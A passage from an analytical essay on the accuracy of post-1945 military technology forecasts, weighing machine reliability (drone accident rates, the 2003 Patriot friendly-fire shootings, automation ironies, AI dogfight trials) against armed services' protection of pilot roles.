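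The scoring rule therefore explains much of the gap between 76 and 14 per cent, though probably not all of it. The two teams scored different forecasts, and neither applied its rule to the other's, so the rule's exact effect is unknown. Other results from Fye and colleagues also suggest that predicting when an event will happen is harder than predicting whether it will. Expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasters expected events too late as often as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the team could not determine why from the data.

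An older study falls between the two. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" An innovation passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised, so "Not Yet" was a fail. About 45 per cent passed. Forecasts about computers and communications were about 80 per cent correct, while those in every other field were below 50 per cent. Kott and Perconti later found much the same divide. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because they were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

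Kahn and Wiener also said roughly how confident they were, which hardly any of these forecasters did. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that this probably meant they expected 90 to 95 innovations to arrive, because they gave a second list of "less likely" developments chances of up to 83 per cent, so the chances for the main list must have been higher. If he is right, their calibration was terrible. Forecasting that a machine will exist is not easy in itself, and the high score for the 1990s forecasts must owe something to what those forecasters chose to predict.

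### How far to trust the 76 per cent

All ten judges worked for the US Army, which had an interest in several of the technologies and in showing that long-term research is worth funding, so they may have been generous. However, Army scientists have also judged Army forecasts harshly. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked senior Army scientists to grade a study that the National Research Council completed for the Army in 1992. The scientists gave it a C. They judged about a quarter of the topics "about right" and thought the study was too optimistic about progress in another quarter.

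These judges applied a harder standard, because they had to say whether the study had got the pace of progress right. They could also list developments that this part of the study had missed, which made up just under a quarter of the topics on their final list. The omissions included the World Wide Web and the use of robots to deal with roadside bombs and search caves. Without the omissions, the share that was about right rises to roughly a third, which is still less than half the share Kott and Perconti found.

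Kott and Perconti did not count how many of the machines that appeared had been predicted, and they regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. A list of forecasters' statements cannot include machines the forecasters never thought of. The 76 per cent therefore measures only how often predicted machines appeared.

The study also removed caveats from the forecasts. A forecast that a technology might be available by 2020 if the research went well became an assertion that it would be available by 2020. Arnold's "may" would likewise become "will". This can unfairly blame a careful forecaster when the technology fails to appear, or give too much credit to one who only mentioned a possibility when it does. It also removes the only evidence of how confident each forecaster was, so the study can't measure calibration.

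No one knows how hard the 81 forecasts were, either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, found it difficult to learn much from any of these three scoring studies, partly because they had no good baseline for comparison. Ordinary educated people surveyed in 1995 might have scored 0.40 on the same statements, or 0.70. The drone with a laser designator was about as easy as a forecast can be, and a score based largely on such forecasts would not be impressive.

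### What O'Hanlon got wrong about robots

O'Hanlon's 2000 book argued against the popular view that a revolution in warfare was under way. It rated the likely progress of 29 technologies up to 2020 as moderate, high or revolutionary. It gave the revolutionary rating only to computer hardware and software, and rated robotics high.

O'Hanlon graded his own list of forecasts in 2018, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He left 19 ratings alone, lowered seven and raised three. Most of his errors were therefore too optimistic, even though he had set out to show that other people were too optimistic. The important exception was robotics, which he raised to "revolutionary". On his scale, that means machines can do important battlefield tasks they could not previously attempt.

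O'Hanlon gives two reasons for having expected too little. He had studied the technologies one at a time, and so underestimated what would happen when small, cheap computers went into many kinds of vehicle. Then the attacks of September 2001 led to wars in which the United States badly wanted to watch and kill people from the air without risking a pilot. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2020), he puts the Pentagon's inventory of uncrewed vehicles at about 20,000 and says that the hardest thing to predict was how military organisations would respond to new technology.

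O'Hanlon graded his own predictions on a scale that he admits is subjective, and he did so before the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both sides have used small drones in enormous numbers. He thought he had been too cautious about robots, but he also found that drones and the other new systems had "generally not displaced the other kinds of systems that preceded them". A forecaster could therefore have been correctly more optimistic than O'Hanlon about robots and still have been wrong to expect crewed aircraft to disappear.

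### Forecasting machines and forecasting jobs

Research on older predictions found similar results. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

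The historian Jill Lepore had a similar impression of a 1968 book of predictions about 2018. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future* (2018), she writes that most of the expected machines had been invented, but most of them had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". This is weaker evidence than Wise's because Lepore did not score the predictions one by one.

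The end of a military role is an effect of this kind. The machine has to work, and then an army has to buy it, trust it, reorganise around it and stop training people for the old job. A forecaster who correctly predicts the machine can still be wrong about any of these later steps, so the 76 per cent can't serve as a base rate for forecasts that a role will end.

None of these studies scored forecasts that a human role would end, so the right base rate for them is unknown. The only evidence left is a handful of famous cases since 1945, and the role did not end in any of them. Forecasts about machines have a different record, and only that record comes from anything like a systematic sample.

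## The view that the machines were not reliable enough

On one view, the roles survived because a machine can pass every test and still fail in ordinary service. Forecasters saw a machine work on a test range and assumed it would work anywhere, but armed forces then found that they still needed trained people for when it failed. This explanation fits the scored forecasts since 1945, in which engineers demonstrated all six machines but armed forces fielded only two.

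The view can be right even if machines are better than people on average. An air force whose software flew better than its pilots on most days could still sensibly keep the pilots if they rescued enough of the flights on which the software failed.

### What a demonstration leaves out

The organisers of a demonstration choose the weather, the terrain, the target and the hour. The engineers who built the machine are there to adjust it, the radio link works, and nobody shoots at it. These conditions are sensible for testing whether an idea can work at all, but they are also the conditions in which it is most likely to work.

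Even a perfect score in a fair test can leave a machine's reliability uncertain. Suppose a drone completes all 20 of its test flights. A drone that fails on 1 per cent of its flights would do this 82 per cent of the time. One that fails on 14 per cent of its flights, which would be useless to most air forces, would still do it about 5 per cent of the time.

Small failure rates matter because armed forces fly so many sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). If the chance of failure on each sortie is *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* sorties is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a demonstration, a career of 2,000 sorties and a short war.

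| Failure rate per sortie | Chance of any failure in 20 test flights | Chance of any failure in 2,000 sorties | Expected failures in 40,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | Almost 100% | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 86% | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 18% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 0.4 |

A drone that fails once in a thousand sorties will almost certainly look flawless in its demonstration, but an air force that flies it 40,000 times should expect about 40 failures. Crewed aircraft fail too, so the argument for keeping a pilot depends on the pilot preventing some of those failures from becoming crashes.

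An enemy can make failures happen together, but the table treats them as separate accidents. Most drones depend on a radio link to their operators and on satellite signals to find their position. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, while a more sophisticated transmitter sends false ones. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software, whereas pilots differ from each other and can improvise.

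Ukraine's experience with Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals, shows how quickly an enemy can learn. The shell was very accurate when it arrived in 2022, but Russian jamming then threw it off target so often that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using it the following year. No test before 2022 could have measured how well Excalibur would work against an opponent who had spent a year studying it.

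### From the Kettering Bug to Vietnam

Early uncrewed aircraft were unreliable even without enemy interference. *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Clark, 2000), a history by a US Air Force bomber pilot, describes the Kettering Bug, a small biplane full of explosives that the US Army ordered in January 1918. Preset controls were supposed to guide it to a target up to 40 miles away. Only eight of its 36 test flights succeeded, and it needed a better catapult, engine and gyroscopes. A crash usually destroyed the aircraft and left little evidence of the cause, so the engineers learned less from failures than they might have.

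Radio control improved reliability, but not enough. During the Second World War the Army Air Forces filled worn-out bombers with more than 18,500 pounds of explosives or with napalm. A pilot and a technician took off in each bomber, set the controls and parachuted out over England, and a second aircraft steered the bomber towards Germany by radio. None of the bombers succeeded. Some crashed or missed, and the Germans shot others down. The US Navy did better in the Pacific, where about half of the 46 attack drones it launched in September and October 1944 hit their targets.

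In Vietnam, the Air Force sent a converted target drone called the Lightning Bug to photograph missile sites and airfields. It flew 3,435 reconnaissance sorties in Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1975. At first many drones were badly damaged when they parachuted into jungle, rice paddies or the sea, so the Air Force began catching them in mid-air with helicopters. Even then, the average drone lasted only about three and a half missions. This means that drones were lost on at most about 29 per cent of missions. The rate was lower if any drones survived the war, but it was still far higher than any air force would accept for aircraft with crews.

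Yet the Air Force kept using the drones. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 that was gathering electronic intelligence with 31 people aboard. Six months later the Air Force had a version of the Lightning Bug that could do this work. The drones often failed to return, but this didn't prevent them from taking over dangerous tasks, because nobody died when one was lost.

Clark also describes the opposite case, a drone that became reliable but still replaced nobody. Compass Arrow was a stealthy drone designed to photograph China from 78,000 feet. It had serious problems with its engine, fuel tanks, navigation and recovery system, but engineers solved them one by one. In eight test missions in 1971 it flew for up to four hours at a time, and its navigation error was less than 0.5 per cent of the distance flown, according to the final report. By then the war in Vietnam was winding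 down, and President Nixon's opening to China had made flights over that country unwise. The programme had cost more than $200 million against an original estimate of about $35 million, and the Air Force had no mission for the aircraft.

### Accident rates since the Predator

The US Air Force's figures for Class A mishaps allow a more precise comparison. These are its most serious accidents, which kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cause damage above a set sum ($2.5 million in recent years). The rate is usually given per 100,000 flying hours.

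The Predator, the first armed drone in wide use, crashed often. A commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its accident rate had fallen to about 6.6 per 100,000 flying hours, and was dropping faster than the F-16's had when that fighter was new. The commander also thought it "unfair" to call the rate high, because the small Predator fleet flew so much. Heavy use would explain a large number of crashes, but the rate already accounts for hours flown.

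The drones that followed did much better. The Reaper had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 flying hours in fiscal 2017, according to *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (Air Force Times, 2018). That is 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The Global Hawk had only one Class A mishap between fiscal 2012 and May 2018, when the article was published, while its flying hours nearly tripled.

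Crewed aircraft were still safer overall. They had 0.94 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2021, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). Air Force Times later reported fiscal 2023 rates of 1.18 for crewed aircraft and 2.91 for uncrewed aircraft. At those rates, the chance of a Class A mishap over 3,000 flight hours would be about 3.5 per cent in crewed aircraft and 8.4 per cent with drones. The gap had narrowed a lot since the early Predators, but drones still had about two and a half times as many serious accidents per hour.

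People flew the drones from the ground, so these figures measure the aircraft and crew together and show little about how a drone would do without its crew. Air Force Times linked the fall in drone accidents partly to operators getting more practice.

An accident in August 2025 shows what such a crew does. A Reaper over the Middle East was 19 hours into its first flight since a complete engine change, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*, when a damaged wire in the fuel system stopped the engine. The crew, in South Dakota, tried to keep the aircraft aloft, and the pilot glided it for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing, as Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported. The landing gear buckled, and U.S. forces destroyed the drone where it lay. The crew could not save the aircraft, but they controlled where it came down, which might matter a great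 deal over a town.

Accident rates also exclude aircraft lost to enemy action. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet*, published in April 2026, counts at least 35 Reapers lost over the previous few years. Twelve were lost in accidents, while Yemen's Houthis shot down seven and at least 16 were lost over Iran. About two-thirds of the losses would be missing from the safety statistics. These were heavy losses for a fleet that numbered 230 in September 2024. By peacetime measures, though, flying was becoming safer. The Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026).

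Some people still saw an advantage in uncrewed aircraft after the losses over Iran. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who had overseen Reaper pilots, told Task & Purpose that losing drones was far better than sending a hundred aircraft to rescue one pilot. As with the Lightning Bug, an uncrewed aircraft can fail more often than a crewed one and still be the better choice.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

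That advantage disappears when a machine's mistake kills people on its own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

Patriot combines a radar and computers with missiles that can hit aircraft or other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. The Army at first told its units not to use the automatic mode. In 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to direct each engagement,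 and afterwards the Army had great confidence in the mode.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, makes it possible to follow what happened:

1. The Tornado carried a device that automatically answers a coded radio signal to identify the aircraft as friendly. Ground crew checked it before the engines started, but it later failed, most likely because its power supply did. Some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit.
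2. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and so did not have a full picture of the traffic overhead. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
3. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. That description covered missiles from all over the world, and was much broader than the Iraqi threat required.
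4. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal and got no reply.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. They were also defending against what looked like an attack on their own position.

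After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley's account of the next shooting suggests that this precaution helped cause it. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, making a launcher ready allowed the system to fire. The interceptor searched for the non-existent missile with its own sensor and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

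Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in 1992 and might read the events as vindication. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reached a similar judgment about the system's design. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and poorly suited to this war. Heavy missile attacks would have justified such a procedure, but in 30 days there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

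Patriot was very accurate but still dangerous, because friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles. It engaged all nine enemy missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable one. It also attacked two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven engagements were against its own side. That was about one attack for every 20,000 coalition flights, though the error rate per encounter must have been higher, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery. In a trial with nine target missiles and no friendly aircraft, the same performance would have been a great success.

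The armed forces' response to the errors is some of the best evidence for the reliability view, because they gave decisions back to people. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, which raises the separate question of who should answer for a machine's error.

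### The work left to the operator

Both Patriot shootings happened with trained people at the controls. Twenty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such people often fail. She wrote mostly about factories and power plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by for emergencies.

In this argument, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

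Taking over from a machine is hard because it happens when something unusual is going on, so it calls for more skill than ordinary work. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people only really learn how a process behaves by controlling it, so an operator who was once an expert may be a beginner by the time the emergency comes. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to take over suddenly can't do.

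Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more information into account, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

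Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. According to Hawley, the US Army did the reverse after the 1991 war, reducing both the training and the experience of Patriot crews. After the 2003 shootings, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

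Bainbridge suggested remedies such as having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. But a simulator can't prepare operators for a specific fault that nobody has thought of. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to the human factors profession's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

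Bainbridge's argument helps explain why a role can survive after a machine takes over most of its tasks. The few tasks left may be the hardest, and they still need a trained person. But the argument also implies that this person will often be unable to help, which is a difficulty for the reliability view. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If so, such a crew does not make the system safe, although the armed force may keep it in the belief that it does. Public evidence may understate how often crews help, because an inquiry follows when a crew wrongly allows a shot, but there may be no public record when a crew rightly stops one.

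### When the software beat the pilot

Cases where the machine did well also test the reliability view. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality headset and won 5 to 0.

The contest was fair as a test of manoeuvring, but the software had a large advantage in information because the simulation gave it the exact position and movement of its opponent at all times. In a real fight, a pilot has to find the enemy by eye or with sensors and can easily lose track of it. The program also often flew head-on at the opponent and shot as they passed. US training rules forbid this because the aircraft might collide, but a simulated collision harms no one.

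In December 2022 software of this kind began flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force has not said who won. The X-62A had no radar of its own at the time and relied on a data link for its opponent's position. Safety pilots aboard could switch the software off, but never had to during the dogfights.

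The dogfights were a remarkable achievement, but they give little idea of a failure rate. There were 21 test flights by the time they ended, and even 21 perfect flights would be compatible with a failure rate of about 13 per cent. The flights also did not all test the same machine, because the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing.

Later flights came closer to how modern fighters usually fight, at long range. In May and June 2025 software from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen E against a real opposing aircraft beyond visual range. It manoeuvred the Gripen and told the pilot aboard when to fire. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28, an uncrewed wingman, destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile. The MQ-28 worked with a crewed fighter, and a person aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Neither test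 included an enemy trying to defeat the machine, and in both the machine took over some difficult tasks while people kept others, including the decision to fire.

### Better machines, same roles

Machines became much more reliable but the human roles remained, which is evidence against the reliability view. The accident rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 6.6 per 100,000 hours for the Predator to 1.4 for the Reaper in 2017. The number of military pilots did not fall by a comparable share. If unreliable machines had been the main obstacle to removing people, such a large improvement should have removed a good part of that obstacle.

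Supporters of this view can answer that these were the wrong improvements. The Reaper became safer for a ground crew to fly, but fighter pilots would become unnecessary only if machines could cope with jamming, deception and confused situations with much less human help. Progress on those abilities is harder to measure. This answer is reasonable, and the Patriot case supports it, because the system failed in a confused situation after performing well against the targets its designers had in mind.

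The view can be made to fit any result, because no machine is perfectly reliable and supporters of the view can always attribute a role's survival to the remaining failures. To make it testable, they have to state in advance how reliable a machine must be before it can replace a particular person. The Lightning Bug drone suggests that the required reliability can be very low for photographing enemy territory, but one mistake in every 20,000 flights was too many when the task was shooting at aircraft in a sky full of friendly ones.

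Reliability also can't explain why armed forces with similar machines use people differently. For example, the US Air Force kept pilots at forward bases to land its drones by hand while the Army's drones landed automatically.

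## The view that the armed services protected their own roles

The US Army and the US Air Force differed over more than landing. They flew closely related drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Army let enlisted soldiers operate them, while the Air Force insisted for years on officers who had qualified in crewed aircraft. Reliability can't easily explain this, so many people think instead that pilots ran the Air Force and protected the pilot's job.

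When an air force asks whether a task needs a pilot, the people with the most relevant experience are pilots, who have spent their careers assuming that it does. They can answer honestly and still be wrong, so this view doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. If this view is right, the forecasters went wrong because they judged the machines but overlooked the people who would decide whether to buy them.

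### Who flew the drones, and who landed them

Until 2010 the Air Force used only pilots of crewed aircraft to fly its drones, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014). It then created a separate career for officers who would fly only drones, although their ten months of training still included learning to fly a small crewed aircraft. The Navy also used pilots of crewed aircraft. The Army and the Marine Corps gave the job to enlisted personnel and did not separate the roles of pilot and sensor operator.

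The Air Force had about 400 drone pilots in 2008 and 1,350 in 2013, which was still too few. But GAO found that the service had not considered whether enlisted personnel or civilians could do the work. In March 2016, pilots on loan from crewed aircraft filled 37 per cent of drone pilot posts, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site. The Air Force later let enlisted personnel fly the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, in line with a defence law passed in 2016.

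Landing was a separate dispute. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes the Army's system, in which a radar on the ground tracked a transponder on the drone and software sent the drone commands for speed, pitch and roll to keep it on a safe descent. If a gust pushed the drone too far off course, the software flew it around for another attempt. A manager at the company that made the Shadow, one of the Army's smaller drones, said the system had handled over 100,000 missions and caused very few landing accidents.

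Air Force crews in Nevada flew the Predator by satellite and then handed it to a pilot at the airfield in Afghanistan, who landed it over a local radio link. The commander at Kandahar said this pilot was typing on a keyboard and "looking through a soda straw". By the end of a mission the Predator had burned most of its fuel, so it was light and hard to land in a crosswind.

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, blamed the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of its budget. The Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. The Pentagon attributed 36 per cent of those losses to human error, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing.

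These figures support a smaller complaint than the one Young made. Fifteen per cent of 65 is about ten aircraft. Malenic reported in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones* that Young himself estimated automatic landing could have prevented about a sixth of the losses, or eleven. The Air Force would still have lost more than fifty Predators. The figures also don't show that the Army did better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Pentagon spokesman said that there were no data for a comparison and that many of the "human error" accidents came from problems with the ground station. The Register (2009) noted that news outlets reported Young's crash figures differently and that his staff then issued corrections.

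Pilots had done better in an earlier comparison. *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), a history by a retired Air Force colonel, describes Army operators in the mid-1990s crashing Hunter drones "at an alarming rate", while trained military aviators flew the first Predators over Bosnia very reliably. But the two groups flew different aircraft, so this comparison doesn't show much either.

The Air Force's Global Hawks already landed automatically, so the service had no blanket objection to the feature. It told Young that it would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones, according to Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*. Twelve years later, CSIS found that it was still sending pilots abroad to land drones by hand. Stronger evidence of a protected role than this delay is GAO's finding that the Air Force was short of drone pilots and had not studied whether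 anyone other than an officer could do the job.

### The argument of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald became interested in drones while interviewing troops who called in air strikes. Marines at one base explained why they did not trust a drone to attack close to their own positions. Then one of them said, "we may not like it, but unmanned is inevitable."

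In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald argue that the mix of unmanned weapons the United States bought was not inevitable. They argue that better technology can't explain why it bought remotely operated aircraft instead of long-range conventional missiles, or why it did so little to improve its mines. Total spending can't explain these choices either, because someone has to choose a weapon before money can go to it. Neither explains why the Air Force, a service of pilots, bought more large drones than anyone else.

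In this account, the most important factor is service identity, an armed service's shared view of what it is for and which jobs carry prestige. Many Air Force officers, for example, believe their service exists to win wars through strategic air power, and they accept a drone more readily if it serves that purpose. Two beliefs also influenced what the services bought. One was that new technology brings sudden revolutions in warfare, which reward whoever adopts it first. The other was that Americans stop supporting a war when too many of their own troops die.

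Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment for decades, did the most to spread the belief in revolutions. He had little money to spend on weapons, so he cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. The belief about casualties came from officers' own experience in Vietnam. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Macdonald said that this experience made the belief much harder to dislodge. Schneider added that later research had found that Americans tolerate casualties better when they expect to win, but that the armed forces had gone on teaching the simpler version.

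Schneider and Macdonald studied doctrine, budgets and other military documents, and interviewed people who had made the decisions. Rhodes notes in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* that they interviewed William Perry, a former secretary of defence. They used process tracing, which means checking whether the supposed cause of a decision was present at each stage. For example, if fear of casualties led the military to buy a drone, the officers who chose it should have held that fear beforehand, their doctrine should mention it, and the money should have followed once those officers had influence.

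The career of General John Jumper, a fighter pilot, comes close to such a chain. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American F-16, and the Americans had to mount a complicated rescue. Jumper was closely involved, and later said it had made him think about using uncrewed aircraft for such missions. In 2000 he was running the Air Force's combat command when the service began a project to arm the Predator. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a study that credits the armed Predator mainly to Jumper's vision.

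So the book does not say that fighter pilots blocked drones. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who is married to a fighter pilot, thinks they "got a bad rap", since they were the main buyers. Her complaint is about what they bought. They chose a few expensive, remotely operated aircraft over large numbers of cheap ones, and later became too interested in drones that would fight like fighters. (She and Macdonald have argued separately that believers in military revolutions also forgot about cost.)

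Hutto's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* finds the causal process "somewhat ambiguous". The book gives much of the credit to individual champions, but wars repeatedly determine which of them succeed. Schneider concedes part of this, as she thinks General Atomics, which makes the Predator, would probably have failed without the attacks of September 2001. Rhodes wanted more on operational demand. The Predator could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could, which was an ordinary operational reason to buy it.

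Service identity is also hard to test as an explanation, because it can account both for the drones that officers rejected and for the ones they adopted. Hutto reports the book's claim that the Air Force took up drones partly because it felt insecure as an independent service and wanted the missions. Schneider has at least made a prediction that could count against the theory. She expects the Marine Corps to be the first American service to adopt cheap drones in great numbers, because Marines care less about which kind of mission they are given.

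A reviewer in the CIA's own journal objected in 2026 that the book barely covers the agency, which helped to create the Predator. In the early 1990s the CIA was developing the Predator's forerunner, the Gnat 750, for use in the Balkans. The journal has an obvious interest in crediting the CIA, but the omission does weaken the book's argument. The CIA was not built around fighter pilots, so its choices would have been a useful test of whether service identity held drones back elsewhere. The test would have been imperfect because the CIA had a special reason to want drones after 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down one of its U-2 spy planes and put the pilot on trial.

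### Requirements, budgets and promotion

A service can protect a role without anyone ordering it. Buying a weapon starts with a requirement, an official list of what the weapon must do. If officers write that list by describing the work of an existing crew, the best match will be another crewed machine, or an expensive copy of one without a cockpit.

A drone project can also fail because of its requirements, even when nobody set out to stop it. In the late 1980s the Air Force and the Navy planned a shared reconnaissance drone. The Navy asked for a metal body and mid-air recovery by helicopter. Ehrhard thinks these requirements were sensible at sea, but they reduced the range and speed that the Air Force wanted. The development contract grew from $70 million in 1989 to $187 million in 1993, and the Pentagon cancelled the drone that October.

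Even a good drone has to compete for money with crewed aircraft that already have supporters. Ehrhard calculates that the intelligence budget provided more than 40 per cent of American drone funding between about 1960 and 2000. Much of this came through the National Reconnaissance Office, whose name the government kept secret until 1992. When the Air Force took over airborne reconnaissance in 1974, it kept the crewed aircraft and dropped the drones. After the Cold War, when budgets fell again, a senior fighter pilot told Ehrhard, "we can't afford to have anything but shooters."

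Promotions today affect who will make these choices in twenty years. According to a study covered in Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds*, the promotion rate to major was 13 per cent lower for drone pilots than for their peers, and their job was less esteemed. If drone pilots rarely become generals, few senior officers will advocate for drones.

This has become less true. GAO's *Air Force Pilot Promotion Rates Have Increased* (2019) found that drone pilots' promotion rates had been generally similar to other pilots' since 2013. Air Force officials said that the separate career had produced more competitive candidates, which suggests that some of the earlier gap arose because the service had been sending less competitive officers to fly drones. A large gap remained in promotion to colonel, two ranks above major. In 2016 the Air Force promoted 20 per cent of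 eligible drone pilots and 63 per cent of eligible fighter pilots, according to *Stars and Stripes*, though so few drone pilots were eligible that one or two promotions could change their rate a lot.

Staff jobs, which officers need for promotion, were also scarce for drone pilots. In fiscal 2018 the Air Force had 83 staff jobs that called for a drone pilot and 330 that called for a fighter pilot. It needed 2,404 drone pilots and 3,951 fighter pilots in total, so there was one staff job for every 29 drone pilots and one for every 12 fighter pilots. Officials said drone pilots had fewer staff jobs because the career was new. That is plausible, but the shortage would still leave them with less influence for some time.

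### From the X-47B to a tanker

Schneider and Macdonald find the strongest service identity in the Navy. On 10 July 2013 an X-47B, a tailless uncrewed jet about the size of a fighter, landed twice on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush off Virginia. Landing on a moving deck is among the hardest things a naval pilot does. On a third approach that day, the X-47B detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield on shore. In 2015 it refueled in flight from a tanker aircraft.

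The Navy meant to follow it with a carrier drone for surveillance and strikes, but officials and legislators argued for years about what the new drone should do. Senator John McCain and others wanted a stealthy bomber that could reach well-defended targets, while the Navy leaned towards a cheaper aircraft that would mostly watch poorly defended ones. In its February 2016 budget proposal, the Navy dropped both ideas and asked for an uncrewed tanker. In 2018 it chose Boeing to build the tanker, the MQ-25.

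Critics such as Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who chaired the book launch, thought the Navy had turned a potentially brilliant idea into a flying fuel tank. Macdonald blamed the Navy's identity and the lack of a champion inside the service. Schneider added that the Navy's aviators, surface sailors and submariners compete mostly with each other, which leaves outsiders with little influence.

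Making the MQ-25 a tanker suits naval pilots. Super Hornet strike fighters currently refuel other aircraft, which keeps them from combat missions. The MQ-25 would take over refueling and leave the pilots with the more prestigious work. It should deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the carrier, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). Crewed fighters could then also strike from farther away.

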